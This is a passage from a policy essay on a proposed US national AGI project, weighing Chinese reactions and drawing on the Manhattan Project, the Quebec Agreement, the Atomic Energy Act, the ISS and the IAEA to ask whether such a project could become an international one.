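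A more worrying objection concerns how rivals would react. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that China would try to stop the United States from building a weapon that could dominate it. China could steal the model, hack the data centres or even attack them. Announcing the project as a race to AGI would give Beijing a reason to fear it and a rough idea of where to strike. The project's supporters can answer that American companies are already building the same systems with weaker protection.

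As an alternative, the Capitol participants discussed a government hub for advanced AI, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. It would combine intelligence, company reports and emergency plans, but would not direct research. The Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, has taken on some of this coordinating work, so Washington is closer to the critics' alternative than to a Manhattan Project.

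### Could a national project become a joint one?

The original Manhattan Project involved Britain and Canada as well as the United States. Under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill merged Britain's bomb programme into the American one and promised not to use the weapon against anyone else without each other's consent. Canada supplied uranium and hosted a laboratory. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, including Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union.

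The partnership did not last. In August 1946, while the UN was discussing Baruch's plan, Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had kept their agreement so secret that most members of Congress had never heard of it. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952, and the two countries did not resume close nuclear cooperation until 1958.

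Allies who joined an American AI project could be treated the same way. The United States needed British science and Canadian uranium much less once it had built a bomb. It now needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories, but that dependence could shrink too. Allies would be wise to settle their rights before the project produced anything decisive, and to have Congress approve them openly.

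The International Space Station shows that a national project can also open up successfully to other countries. Reagan announced an American station in 1984 and invited allies to join. Russia became a partner in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and while the American programme was struggling with costs. The United States took in its old rival once it feared Russia less and had more use for its help. An AI project started out of fear of China would begin in the opposite conditions.

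A national project would probably delay other kinds of joint laboratory as well. Officials would classify research that companies now publish, restrict the companies' staff from working abroad, and give the project priority for chips. A safety-only laboratory would find it harder to study current models. China would have a stronger reason to start its own project, which would make a shared US-China laboratory even less likely. But the middle powers might try harder to build a joint laboratory of their own once military secrecy cut them off from frontier research.

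The best argument that a national project could lead to a joint one is that it would bring the models, staff and computers under a single owner. In 1946 Truman could offer to share atomic technology because his government controlled it. A president making a similar offer about AI today would first have to persuade or compel several companies. With a national project in place, other governments would have one party to negotiate with, and the project's secure sites could become the joint laboratory's first buildings.

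The Foundation for American Innovation expects the international stage to come after the domestic one. It points out that the impetus for the International Atomic Energy Agency came from the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which grew out of the Manhattan Project. But the agency opened eleven years after the report, when three countries already had the bomb. Governments gave it inspectors and a technical assistance programme instead of the mines and plants that Lilienthal's consultants had wanted an international agency to run.
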